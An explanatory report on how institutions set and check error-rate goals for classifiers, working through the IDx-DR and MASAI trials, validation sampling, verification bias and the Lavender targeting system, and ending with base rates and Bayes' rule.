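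The sensitivity estimate also depends on how missing results are handled. The main analysis left out 33 patients who had an expert grading but no result from the system. Ten of them had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses would lower the observed sensitivity to 83%, and counting them as flags would raise it to 88%. Counting them as flags is closer to how the system should work in practice, because under its instructions doctors should retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. Another 40 patients had no expert grading. In the worst case, where the system was wrong about all of them, Abràmoff and colleagues put sensitivity at 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. That interval still excludes 75%, but it is now entirely below 85%.

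How hard a goal is to meet also depends on the reference standard. An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where experts judged the same photographs that the system analyzed. In the trial, the experts had better photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and could therefore find disease that the system had little chance of detecting. An 85% goal against the trial's standard may be harder to meet than a 95% goal against the laboratory study's.

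The trial report gives two reasons for choosing 85%: the number of patients the researchers expected to enrol and the regulator's requirements. Neither explains why it would be tolerable to miss 15 in every 100 patients with the disease.

Weighing missed cases against unnecessary referrals gives a partial answer. Among the 819 patients, IDx-DR missed 25 cases and spared 556 healthy people a referral. Referring everyone would have found the 25 cases but also sent those 556 people to a specialist, so the system is the better choice only if a miss is less than about 22 times as bad as an unnecessary eye examination. Someone who thinks a miss is worse than that should refer every patient. Official advice in the US is that everyone with diabetes should have regular eye examinations, but fewer than half keep to the schedule.

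The FDA's reasoning was less numerical. In its decision summary, available on the *IDx-DR* page of Innolitics, a medical software firm, the agency calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds". It treats a false flag as a minor harm because it leads to an examination the patient should be having anyway. It considers misses more serious but notes that the disease progresses slowly, so later screenings may still find it.

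### How US regulators set goals now

After authorising IDx-DR, the FDA created a category for software that diagnoses retinal disease. The current rule, in *Title 21* of the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires developers to test the software under realistic conditions and report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals. The rule sets no minimum for any of these measures, and the 85% and 82.5% do not appear in it. The eCFR text on certain radiology software takes the same approach, listing suitable measures of accuracy and requiring enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each.

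Developers instead agree on goals with the FDA for each product. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of IDx-DR's successor. The FDA again advised on the endpoints and statistics. The researchers registered their plan publicly on 29 March, 26 days after they began enrolling patients. They probably didn't know how the nine-month trial would turn out that early, but registering before enrolling the first patient would have removed the doubt.

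Many later devices reach the market by comparison with an earlier one. The FDA's *TPLC* listing for retinopathy software records devices from AEYE Health and Digital Diagnostics as "substantially equivalent", meaning the FDA judged each as safe and effective as a device already on sale. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* page, the standard for a 2022 update was equivalence to an earlier version. The developer tested the update on images from the original trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. These results are good evidence that the update did no worse on those patients, but weaker evidence about new patients. The comparison also does not test the reasoning behind the original 85%.

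Even a goal fixed in advance may not be binding. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials, with more than 1,200 patients, in which AEYE Health tested its own retinopathy system, AEYE-DS. According to a summary of the FDA file by Innolitics, one version's specificity fell slightly short of its goal. The file described the shortfall as posing no risk because sensitivity was high, and the FDA cleared the device. Accepting such a small shortfall may well have been sensible, but it is hard to see why there was a specificity goal if low specificity was harmless. Patients who travel to unnecessary appointments might also disagree that it was harmless.

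The World Health Organization, by contrast, publishes common goals for tuberculosis tests, which any developer can aim at and any buyer can check.

### Comparison with existing practice: the MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard process, in which two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists always saw the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskiest scans. The trial therefore measured how well radiologists and software did together.

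The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last. These tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The trial was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the AI process was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the rate with two radiologists, but they did not have to show that the AI process lowered the rate.

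There are two reasons to allow a margin. No trial can show that two processes are exactly equal, and the new process may have advantages that make up for slightly worse results. Lång and colleagues say they chose a 20% margin by considering interval cancers together with the radiologists' workload.

With two radiologists, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the 20% increase allowed by the margin would be about 35 more per 100,000. In the first 80,000 women, the AI process cut the number of readings by 44%, or about 92,000 fewer per 100,000 women. At the edge of the margin, the health service would therefore be accepting one more interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved. The researchers did not know the exact saving when they chose the margin, but any margin implies a trade-off of this kind, which is worth estimating before agreeing to the margin.

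Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results, from about 106,000 women:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI process passed narrowly, because the upper end of the interval was below 1.2. The interval includes 1, so the reduction was not statistically significant and the trial did not prove that AI prevents interval cancers.

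Some invented results show how the same margin would apply to other outcomes:

| Ratio of interval cancers (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (0.60 to 0.94) | Better than existing practice |
| 0.95 (0.71 to 1.28) | Inconclusive, although the estimate favours AI |
| 1.10 (1.02 to 1.19) | Non-inferior, and also worse |

The result in the last row is possible in a very large trial, though it looks like a contradiction. The new process would be worse than the old one, but by an amount the researchers had agreed to tolerate. Small losses like this can accumulate. If a hospital replaced its process three times, and each replacement led to 20% more interval cancers than the one before, these cancers would end up 73% more common. An institution can prevent this by comparing every new system with the original process or with a fixed goal.

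The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and means that screening with AI would find about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers. Most of this large gain did not come from a fall in interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is a rise of 1.4 per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would have been needless. Gommers and colleagues found the gain in sensitivity among invasive cancers but not among in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless, so needless treatment is less of a worry, though not ruled out.

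The trial also had a fixed safety limit. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the AI process had to be finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women for the trial to continue. It was finding 6.1, compared with 5.1 for two radiologists. The limit was so low that a process finding 40% fewer cancers than existing practice could have met it. Such a limit may be defensible for stopping a trial early, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whether to adopt the system.

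The standard an AI system must meet in a comparison depends on existing practice. The same review describes a study in Korea, where screening uses a single reader. Detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists had AI support. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the detection rate with one radiologist and AI was 1.04 times the rate with two radiologists, and the rate with AI alone was 0.98 times. Both results were non-inferior. The reviewers calculated a combined figure for MASAI and these two trials but advised readers not to use it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

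MASAI's comparison was unusually easy to interpret because specificity was the same in both groups. Often a new system catches more true cases but also wrongly flags more people. Suppose the existing process catches 70 of 100 true cases and wrongly flags 45 people, while the new one catches 80 and wrongly flags 90. The new process is better only if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false flag, so the institution still has to weigh the two harms.

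### Is it enough to match people?

Developers often argue that a system is acceptable if it makes no more mistakes than the people who do the job now. The best reason to agree is that rejecting a system also harms people, because the hospital or other institution keeps its existing process and its errors. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which screening found only 70% to 72% of breast cancers, even with two readers. If a hospital with those results refused any system with a sensitivity below 90%, the refusal might not protect any patients.

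The case is even stronger where many people are never checked. Suppose 100 people have undiagnosed retinopathy. If half of them see an eye specialist who finds 73% of cases, about 37 get a diagnosis. If all 100 have their eyes photographed at their usual clinic by a system with 87% sensitivity, 87 get one. The real gain would be smaller, because not everyone visits a clinic or follows up a referral. But the system could be somewhat less accurate than a specialist and still find many more cases.

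However, human performance can be a very low standard. The 73% in that example is the highest of three figures for ophthalmologists that Abràmoff and colleagues cite from earlier studies, and the other two are 33% and 34%. A company whose system caught 40% of cases could truthfully claim that it outperformed the specialists in two of the three studies. An institution should measure its own staff on the same cases and against the same reference standard as the system. It should also ask whether it could improve the human process. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so if another radiologist is available, hiring one may be better than using software that only matches a single reader.

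A person and a system with the same error rate can also make different patterns of errors. Radiologists miss different things from one another and from one day to the next, but a fixed system will generally make the same mistake every time it is given the same image. Suppose a person and a system each miss 10% of cases, and the person's misses are independent while the system always misses the same cases. Two checks by the person will miss 1% of cases, but two checks by the system will still miss 10%.

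This bears on the FDA's argument that later screenings would give IDx-DR more chances to find the disease. When researchers put 24 people through the system ten times each, 23 of them got the same result every time. Such consistency is mostly good, but it means that repeating the test on an unchanged eye would find almost nothing new. The FDA's argument works only if the disease becomes easier to detect as it gets worse, and the trial suggests that it does. IDx-DR caught every patient whose retinopathy was beyond the lowest grade that counted as a case, and 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight by the photographic standard. Repeated errors were therefore probably not a serious problem for IDx-DR, but they could be in a welfare system that wrongly flags the same honest family every year.

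Such errors do more harm at scale. Most of the radiologists in the MASAI trial read at least 5,000 scans a year. If one of them developed a habit that missed one extra cancer per 1,000 scans, about five women a year would be affected. The same fault in software that reads a million scans would affect 1,000. Automation also lets institutions check more people. A welfare office that investigates 1,000 honest claimants by hand and wrongly accuses 2% of them harms 20 people. If software lets it check 100,000 with the same error rate, it harms 2,000, so a system can be as accurate as the staff and still produce far more false accusations.

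Surveys suggest that many people want stricter standards for AI than for humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital where software for detecting knee arthritis misclassified its first patient. The team realised it had never settled how often the software was allowed to be wrong, so it asked colleagues in the radiology department. On average, they accepted an error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI.

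The survey had only 44 respondents, including secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists. The researchers excluded one person who would have accepted errors in 80% of cases from AI and 30% from people. Including that answer would narrow the gap between the error rates accepted from people and from AI from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of such cases, and this software did so in 13%. By the department's preferences, the software was therefore unacceptable, while human readers, who were about as accurate, were borderline. Lenskjold and colleagues concluded that AI need not always meet a stricter standard, particularly where staff are scarce.

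*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (2021) found a similar preference in a larger group of eye and skin specialists, radiologists and radiation oncologists. In this group, 64% wanted AI to outperform the average specialist at screening, and 80% wanted it to do so when helping specialists with a diagnosis. Among radiologists and radiation oncologists, 22% wanted a screening system to be better than the best specialist.

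Patients are less consistent. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study in Sweden, participants were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI system for missing a cancer. Most expected technology to work, but two pointed out that an AI system's errors could be systematic and therefore catastrophic. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, by contrast, people with a serious eye disease cared far more about the error rate, and about whether someone or something checked the result, than about whether a human or an AI system decided.

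These preferences matter to an institution that depends on public trust, but they don't settle what the standard should be. An institution can reasonably ask more of software because it worries about systematic errors, but the feeling that machines should never fail is a poor reason to keep a process that fails more often. Matching the human error rate is a sensible minimum if the existing process is tolerable, the institution has measured it fairly, and the system will handle about the same number of cases. If the system will handle many more cases, or will repeat its errors on the same people, the institution should ask for a lower error rate or an independent way to catch the mistakes.

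### What the law requires

Under Articles 9 and 15 of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems define their own test thresholds and declare their systems' level of accuracy. Article 15 also calls for the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which might eventually make developers' claims easier to compare.

These duties will apply from December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as policing and welfare, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

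US federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, when they use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that has a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Before deployment, an agency must test the system in a way that reflects how it will perform in the real world and assess its likely effects. Afterwards, it must monitor the system. The memorandum sets no limit on how much risk the official who signs for the system may accept. It excludes AI in national security systems.

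None of these rules, nor the FDA's rule on retinal software, sets a maximum error rate. This is reasonable, because one number could not suit both a phone call about a benefit claim and an arrest. But a developer who must define a threshold in advance can choose one that its system is sure to pass, so a buyer who wants a demanding standard will usually have to write it into the contract. Armies have even less guidance, because the law of war, which still binds them, sets no permitted error rate either.

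## Drawing the sample that the error rate rests on

Once an institution has set its performance goal, it needs a validation sample to test the system on. The estimated error rate depends on which cases the institution picks and at which threshold, how many it checks, who checks them and what evidence they use.

### Which cases to check

Suppose a welfare office's system scores 100,000 claims and flags 2,000 of them. Investigators check 300 of the flagged claims, picked at random, and find fraud in 270. The estimated false discovery rate is 10%, so about 200 of the 2,000 flagged claimants are probably innocent.

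These 300 checks provide no information about fraud among the 98,000 unflagged claims, so their results would be the same however many frauds the system missed. The system has caught about 1,800 frauds. Its sensitivity is 100% if it missed none, 50% if it missed 1,800, and 10% if it missed 16,200.

To estimate misses, the office has to check unflagged claims as well. If it checks 300 of those at random and finds 3 frauds, or 1%, that suggests about 980 misses among the 98,000 unflagged claims and a sensitivity of 1,800 / 2,780, or 65%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only three frauds. The 95% confidence interval for the 1% runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, so there could be about 330 to 2,840 misses, and the sensitivity could be between 39% and 84%.

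Managers tend to dislike such checks, because 297 of the 300 investigations find nothing and each one bothers an honest claimant. The office can learn more from the same effort by checking a larger share of the claims just below the threshold, where missed fraud is most likely, but it must then weight the results. If it checks 300 of the 8,000 claims nearest the threshold and 300 of the other 90,000, it must count each fraud found in the first group as about 27 and each one in the second as 300.

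The sample also has to match the threshold the office will use. The 10% is an average over all the flagged claims, and flags just above the threshold are usually wrong more often than those with the highest scores. Suppose the error rate is 4% in the top-scoring half of the 2,000 and 16% in the other half. If the office raises the threshold to keep only the top half, it can recalculate the rate from the checks it already has, provided it kept the scores. If it lowers the threshold, it will flag claims that the sample could not have included, and it has to check some of those to find the new rate.

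### Verification bias

Someone who put all 600 of the office's checks into a single table could get badly wrong answers.

| | Fraud | No fraud | Claims checked | Claims in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 30 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 297 | 300 | 98,000 |

Calculated directly from the table, sensitivity is 270 / 273, or 99%, and specificity is 297 / 327, or 91%. After scaling each row up to the size of its group, sensitivity is 65% and specificity is 99.8%. The unscaled rates are misleading because the office checked 15% of the flagged claims and only 0.3% of the others, so it was far more likely to find a fraud that the system had caught than one the system had missed.

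Verification bias arises when a system's output affects which cases get checked and the analysis ignores that. For example, patients often have a biopsy only if they test positive. A hospital that calculates the test's sensitivity from its biopsy records will usually overestimate it.

Scaling up corrects the bias only if the checked cases were chosen at random from their group. An office's existing records seldom meet that condition. If the office investigates unflagged claims only after a tip-off, the investigated claims will contain more fraud than the other unflagged claims, and scaling them up will overstate how much fraud the system misses. If the office never investigates unflagged claims, it can't calculate the sensitivity from its records.

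### How many cases

For a random sample, the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of cases checked. The usual measure is the standard error:

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

Finding 30 errors in 300 cases gives an estimated error rate of 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 6.6% to 13.4%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples and low rates, gives 7.1% to 13.9%.

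| Errors found | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|
| 3 in 30 | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| 30 in 300 | 7.1% to 13.9% |
| 300 in 3,000 | 9.0% to 11.1% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. Population size hardly affects the width unless the sample is a large part of the population, so 300 checks estimate the error rate about as precisely for 37,000 people as for 3.7 million.

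If an office wants the upper end of the interval for its false discovery rate to stay below 10%, a sample of 300 cases can contain at most 19 errors, or 6.3%.

A sample with no errors at all still leaves room for some. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives a rate of about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. An institution that finds no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the institution needs about 3,000 cases without a single error. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/n.)

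If errors turn up, the sample has to be larger. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 cases if there is one error and 6,300 if there are two. A good system can also fail by bad luck. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error.

The same arithmetic applies to the Metropolitan Police's deployment in Ilford, where all 12 facial recognition alerts were correct. With so few alerts, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 22% for the false discovery rate. The Ilford result is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the force has many more alerts from other days, and pooling them gives a much better estimate.

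These formulas assume that errors are independent, but often they are not. If the 300 claims come from 30 caseworkers with ten claims each, one careless caseworker may account for several errors. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between claims from the same caseworker multiplies the variance of the estimated error rate by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The 300 claims then give only as much precision as about 158 independent ones.

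### Who checks them, and against what

A checker who knows that the system flagged a case may lean towards agreeing with the flag. If the sample contains only flagged cases, hiding the score is not enough, because the checker still knows that each one was flagged. The institution can mix in unflagged cases so that the checker can't tell which are which. Checking the unflagged cases also helps it estimate how many cases the system misses.

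At least two people should check each case without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two investigators each examine the 300 flagged claims and get these results:

| | Second investigator: fraud | Second investigator: no fraud |
|---|---|---|
| First investigator: fraud | 258 | 12 |
| First investigator: no fraud | 12 | 18 |

They agree on 276 claims, or 92%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each of them called 90% of the claims fraudulent, and two people who did that at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieved. Here it is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56.

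The disagreements affect the error count most. The investigators agree that 18 claimants are innocent and disagree about another 24. The false discovery rate is 6% if an error requires both votes and 14% if one vote is enough. That range is about as wide as the confidence interval from sampling 300 cases, and checking more claims would not narrow it. The office needs a rule for split decisions before it starts. It could ask a third investigator to decide, or take a majority of three, as the IDx-DR trial did. Where a flag can lead to an arrest or an attack, there is good reason to count every split as an error, because two trained people with time to look could not agree that the flag was right.

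The checkers will be unable to settle some cases, and the office has to decide how to count them, as the IDx-DR researchers did with missing results. If the checkers settle 260 of the 300 and find 26 errors, the rate is 10% among the settled cases, but the rate for all 300 could be anywhere from 8.7% to 22%, depending on how many of the other 40 are errors. If the office leaves those 40 out, it assumes that hard cases are no more likely to be errors than easy ones, which is rarely safe.

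Checkers should use evidence that is independent of the evidence that produced the flag. Suppose 60 of the 300 flagged people are innocent, but the checkers look at the same faulty records as the system and recognise only 30 of them. They will report an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%. Checkers can also err in the other direction. If only 15 people are innocent, and the checkers identify all of them but also wrongly clear 15 guilty people, they will again report 10%, although the true rate is 5%. The confidence interval doesn't account for either kind of mistake.

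### The Lavender sample

In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli military (IDF) used a sample of this kind to approve a system for choosing people to attack. The investigation, for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. The IDF denies much of it.

According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They judged that Lavender was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then gave sweeping approval for its use. At its peak, Lavender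 had marked 37,000 people.

The sample contained only people Lavender had selected, so the 90% is a positive predictive value. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed or its false positive rate.

If the staff checked 300 people and judged 30 of them wrongly identified, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 7% to 14%. Across all 37,000 people, that is roughly 2,600 to 5,100 errors, with a best estimate of 3,700. The range changes little if "several hundred" means a different number. It would be about 2,400 to 5,500 for a sample of 200, and about 2,800 to 4,800 for a sample of 500.

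These are estimates of wrong names on a list, and the number of civilians killed could be very different. The army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked. The officers said that when it did attack, it often bombed family homes, and two of them said it had permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

### Why the 10% need not hold

The interval is valid only if the 37,000 resemble the people in the sample, and the officers' accounts give reasons to doubt this. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the number of people marked depended on where it set the threshold. Suppose the sample came from a threshold that marked 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and a lower threshold added 17,000, 30% of them wrongly. Then 7,100 of the 37,000, or 19%, would be wrongly marked. These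 figures are invented, but one would normally expect lowering a threshold to raise the error rate.

The term "operative" was also loosely defined. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers as well as fighters. Abraham treats the remaining 10% as people outside the military wing, but someone could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to that wing. If 30 of the 270 people judged to be correctly identified were civil defence workers, the error rate under the narrower definition would be 20%. According to B., the army sometimes defined an operative so broadly that the system flagged police and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included such people. A checker who used the same broad definition would have counted them as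 correct identifications.

It is not publicly known what evidence the checkers used. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people for a December 2024 investigation, reported that being named in Hamas files could raise a person's score. If a file wrongly listed a man, a checker who consulted the same file would confirm the mistake. No source has reported that this happened, but an outsider would need to rule it out before relying on the 90% figure.

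The training method made independent checks more important. Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the method as "positive unlabeled learning" from an Israeli officer's presentation, though it could not establish whether the presentation described Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Developers using this method start with some known members and many people whose status is unknown. They can test whether the system recognises known members, but without confirmed civilians they cannot directly measure how often it flags civilians.

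To measure the error rate of its attacks, an army has to sample attacks, because even a correct name could lead to an attack on the wrong person. B. said that militants often passed their phones to a son, an older brother or a stranger, who would then be bombed at home, and that this accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Checking whether a name belongs to a militant would not necessarily reveal who is carrying his phone. If 90% of the names were right and the army then located the right person 90% of the time, it would have both the right name and the right person in only 81% of its attacks.

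### The denials and the limits of the evidence

In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. It also said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must independently verify each target. In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that an authorised officer must approve each target an analyst identifies before a commander decides whether to strike. It added that inclusion in the database can never be the sole basis for an attack, however accurate the data.

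If that is how the army worked in practice, the 10% was an error rate for leads, and the error rate for approved targets depended on how many mistakes the analysts caught. The officers described a very different process, including reviews of about 20 seconds that checked only whether the target was a man. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what happened, and written procedures do not settle that because staff under pressure may not follow them. The IDF's account also does not include a competing error rate.

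Some evidence supports the officers' version. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender gave people scores. Two people told the newspaper that at the start of the war the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, instead of two. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked without any corroboration. In the 2023 presentation, the Israeli officer described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the IDF does not try to predict who is a terrorist. However, he stressed that people made the final decisions.

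None of this confirms the sample or the 90% figure. Ynetnews also reported both, but its sources were unnamed too and may be the same people. Anonymous officers can misremember, know only their own unit's practice or have reasons to criticise the army. They also have good reason to stay anonymous, because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, according to The Washington Post. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, calls the reporting highly limited and difficult to verify. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. The calculations above therefore depend on the report being accurate.

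### The officers' defence

Some of the officers defended the statistical approach. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, because grief and anger can distort judgement and a fixed rule at least applies the same criteria to everyone. But no officer described a test of Lavender and soldiers on the same cases. A soldier's judgement may also be the wrong comparison, because for many of the people on Lavender's list the alternative was probably no attack. B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, and in earlier wars the army had marked only senior commanders for attack at home.

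Another officer argued that it was worth an analyst's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that in war one has to accept the resulting errors. An army that spends hours on each name will attack fewer militants, but the low value of a junior militant is also a reason for more caution. Suppose killing a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a commander, which implies a threshold of 90%. If sparing a junior militant does only a third as much harm as sparing a commander, killing a civilian is 27 times as bad as sparing the junior militant. The threshold then rises to 27/28, or about 96%, so junior militants should need more verification than commanders, while the officer's policy gives them less.

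A third source said that the army treated mistakes statistically, and that officers could go ahead without being sure about an individual because they knew the overall results were fine. But the 10% error rate is an average, and the names just above the threshold may have been little better than guesses.

### Doubt and precautions in the law of war

The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. An army that doubts whether someone is a civilian must consider that person to be one. Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. Neither Israel nor the US has ratified the protocol. However, Wolf (2025) writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify is probably part of customary law, which binds all states.

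Taken literally, the rule on doubt would forbid almost any attack based on a classifier's score, because a score always leaves some doubt. States have not generally read it that way. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that many states object to a strict reading. It concludes that, when in doubt, an army must carefully assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. It also notes that states have hardly addressed the question for wars against armed groups. In those wars, fighters seldom wear uniforms and an army is most likely to want a system like Lavender.

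The US long rejected the presumption that people are protected from attack. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the earlier military manual's concern that fighters would exploit the presumption by mixing with civilians, which could put more civilians at risk. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes a legal duty to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. The duty leaves open how strongly the information must indicate this, so a commander who requires a 60% probability and one who requires 99% could both claim to follow the wording.

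Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population reverses the presumption that each person is a civilian, because it treats everyone as a potential target. The objection seems too strong as a general rule, since an army could use scores only to decide whom to investigate and still presume that each person is a civilian until it has other evidence. But it is a fair criticism of the practice the officers described, in which a high score was nearly enough for an attack.

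The duty to take feasible precautions gives more practical guidance. Wolf interprets "feasible" as a comparison between the civilians a precaution would save and its military cost, such as delay or militants who escape. He argues that one possible precaution is to measure how often the system is wrong, because a commander cannot otherwise tell what further precautions would achieve. In his example, a better set of indicators halves the errors. If two in ten of the people flagged are civilians, this spares 100 people in every 1,000 flagged. If one in 100 is a civilian, it spares five. The same delay could be worth accepting in the first case and not in the second. (Wolf calls these rates of false positives, but they are false discovery rates.)

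Wolf also imagines a system that flags only people who show every indicator of membership. Only 1% of its flags are wrong, but it misses half of the militants. He says that a commander who considers relaxing the requirement must quantify both kinds of error. A sample of flagged people, like the one reported for Lavender, can be used to estimate only the share of wrong flags, because it includes none of the militants the system missed.

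Wolf asks what probability is enough to treat someone as a target but gives no number. An extremely high error rate that human reviewers do not correct could make the attacks indiscriminate, and the law forbids indiscriminate attacks however much military advantage the army would lose by avoiding them. Whether a lower rate is tolerable depends partly on how easily the army could reduce it. For example, a 10% error rate might be lawful if the army had no better way to identify its enemies, but unlawful if it could have halved the rate with a little more work.

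The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target centre around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Spending one more hour on each of 37,000 names would take 300 people about ten days of twelve-hour shifts. If 3,700 of the names were wrong and the extra hour exposed half of those mistakes, 1,850 people would come off the list. The soldiers had other work, and some militants would have escaped in the meantime, so the check may not have been feasible. But an army that knew its error rate was about 10% could have done this calculation before deciding to check less.

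## How the base rate changes what an error rate means

The 10% error rate reported for Lavender was a share of the people it had flagged, so it depended on how common militants were in the population. Developers more often report sensitivity and specificity, which they can measure without knowing how common the condition is. To find out what share of a system's flags will be wrong, an institution has to combine those two figures with the base rate where it will use the system.

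### Bayes' rule for flagged cases

A system can flag a randomly chosen person in two ways. The person may have the condition and the system may catch it, which happens with probability sensitivity × base rate. Or the person may not have it and the system may flag them anyway, with probability false positive rate × (1 − base rate). The positive predictive value is the first probability as a share of the two together:

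positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a case the classifier flags is truly positive. For a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, at a base rate of 1%, that probability is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%.

The same calculation is easier to follow in counts of people. Out of 100,000 people, 1,000 have the condition, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags a tenth of the other 99,000, which is 9,900. So 900 of its 10,800 flags are correct. Here is the same classifier at four base rates, each time with 100,000 people:

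| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | False flags per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% | 111 |

The number of false flags hardly changes between the last two rows, because almost everyone is a non-case in both, but the number of correct flags falls by nine tenths. The top row matters because developers often test on roughly equal numbers of cases and non-cases. In such a test, 90% of this classifier's flags would be correct, but a buyer with a base rate of 1% who expected the same would find that far fewer were.

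*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) retells a real example that the German public health institute published during the Covid pandemic. A rapid test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Only 2% of positive results were correct when 5 people in 10,000 had the virus, compared with 82% when 1,000 in 10,000 had it.

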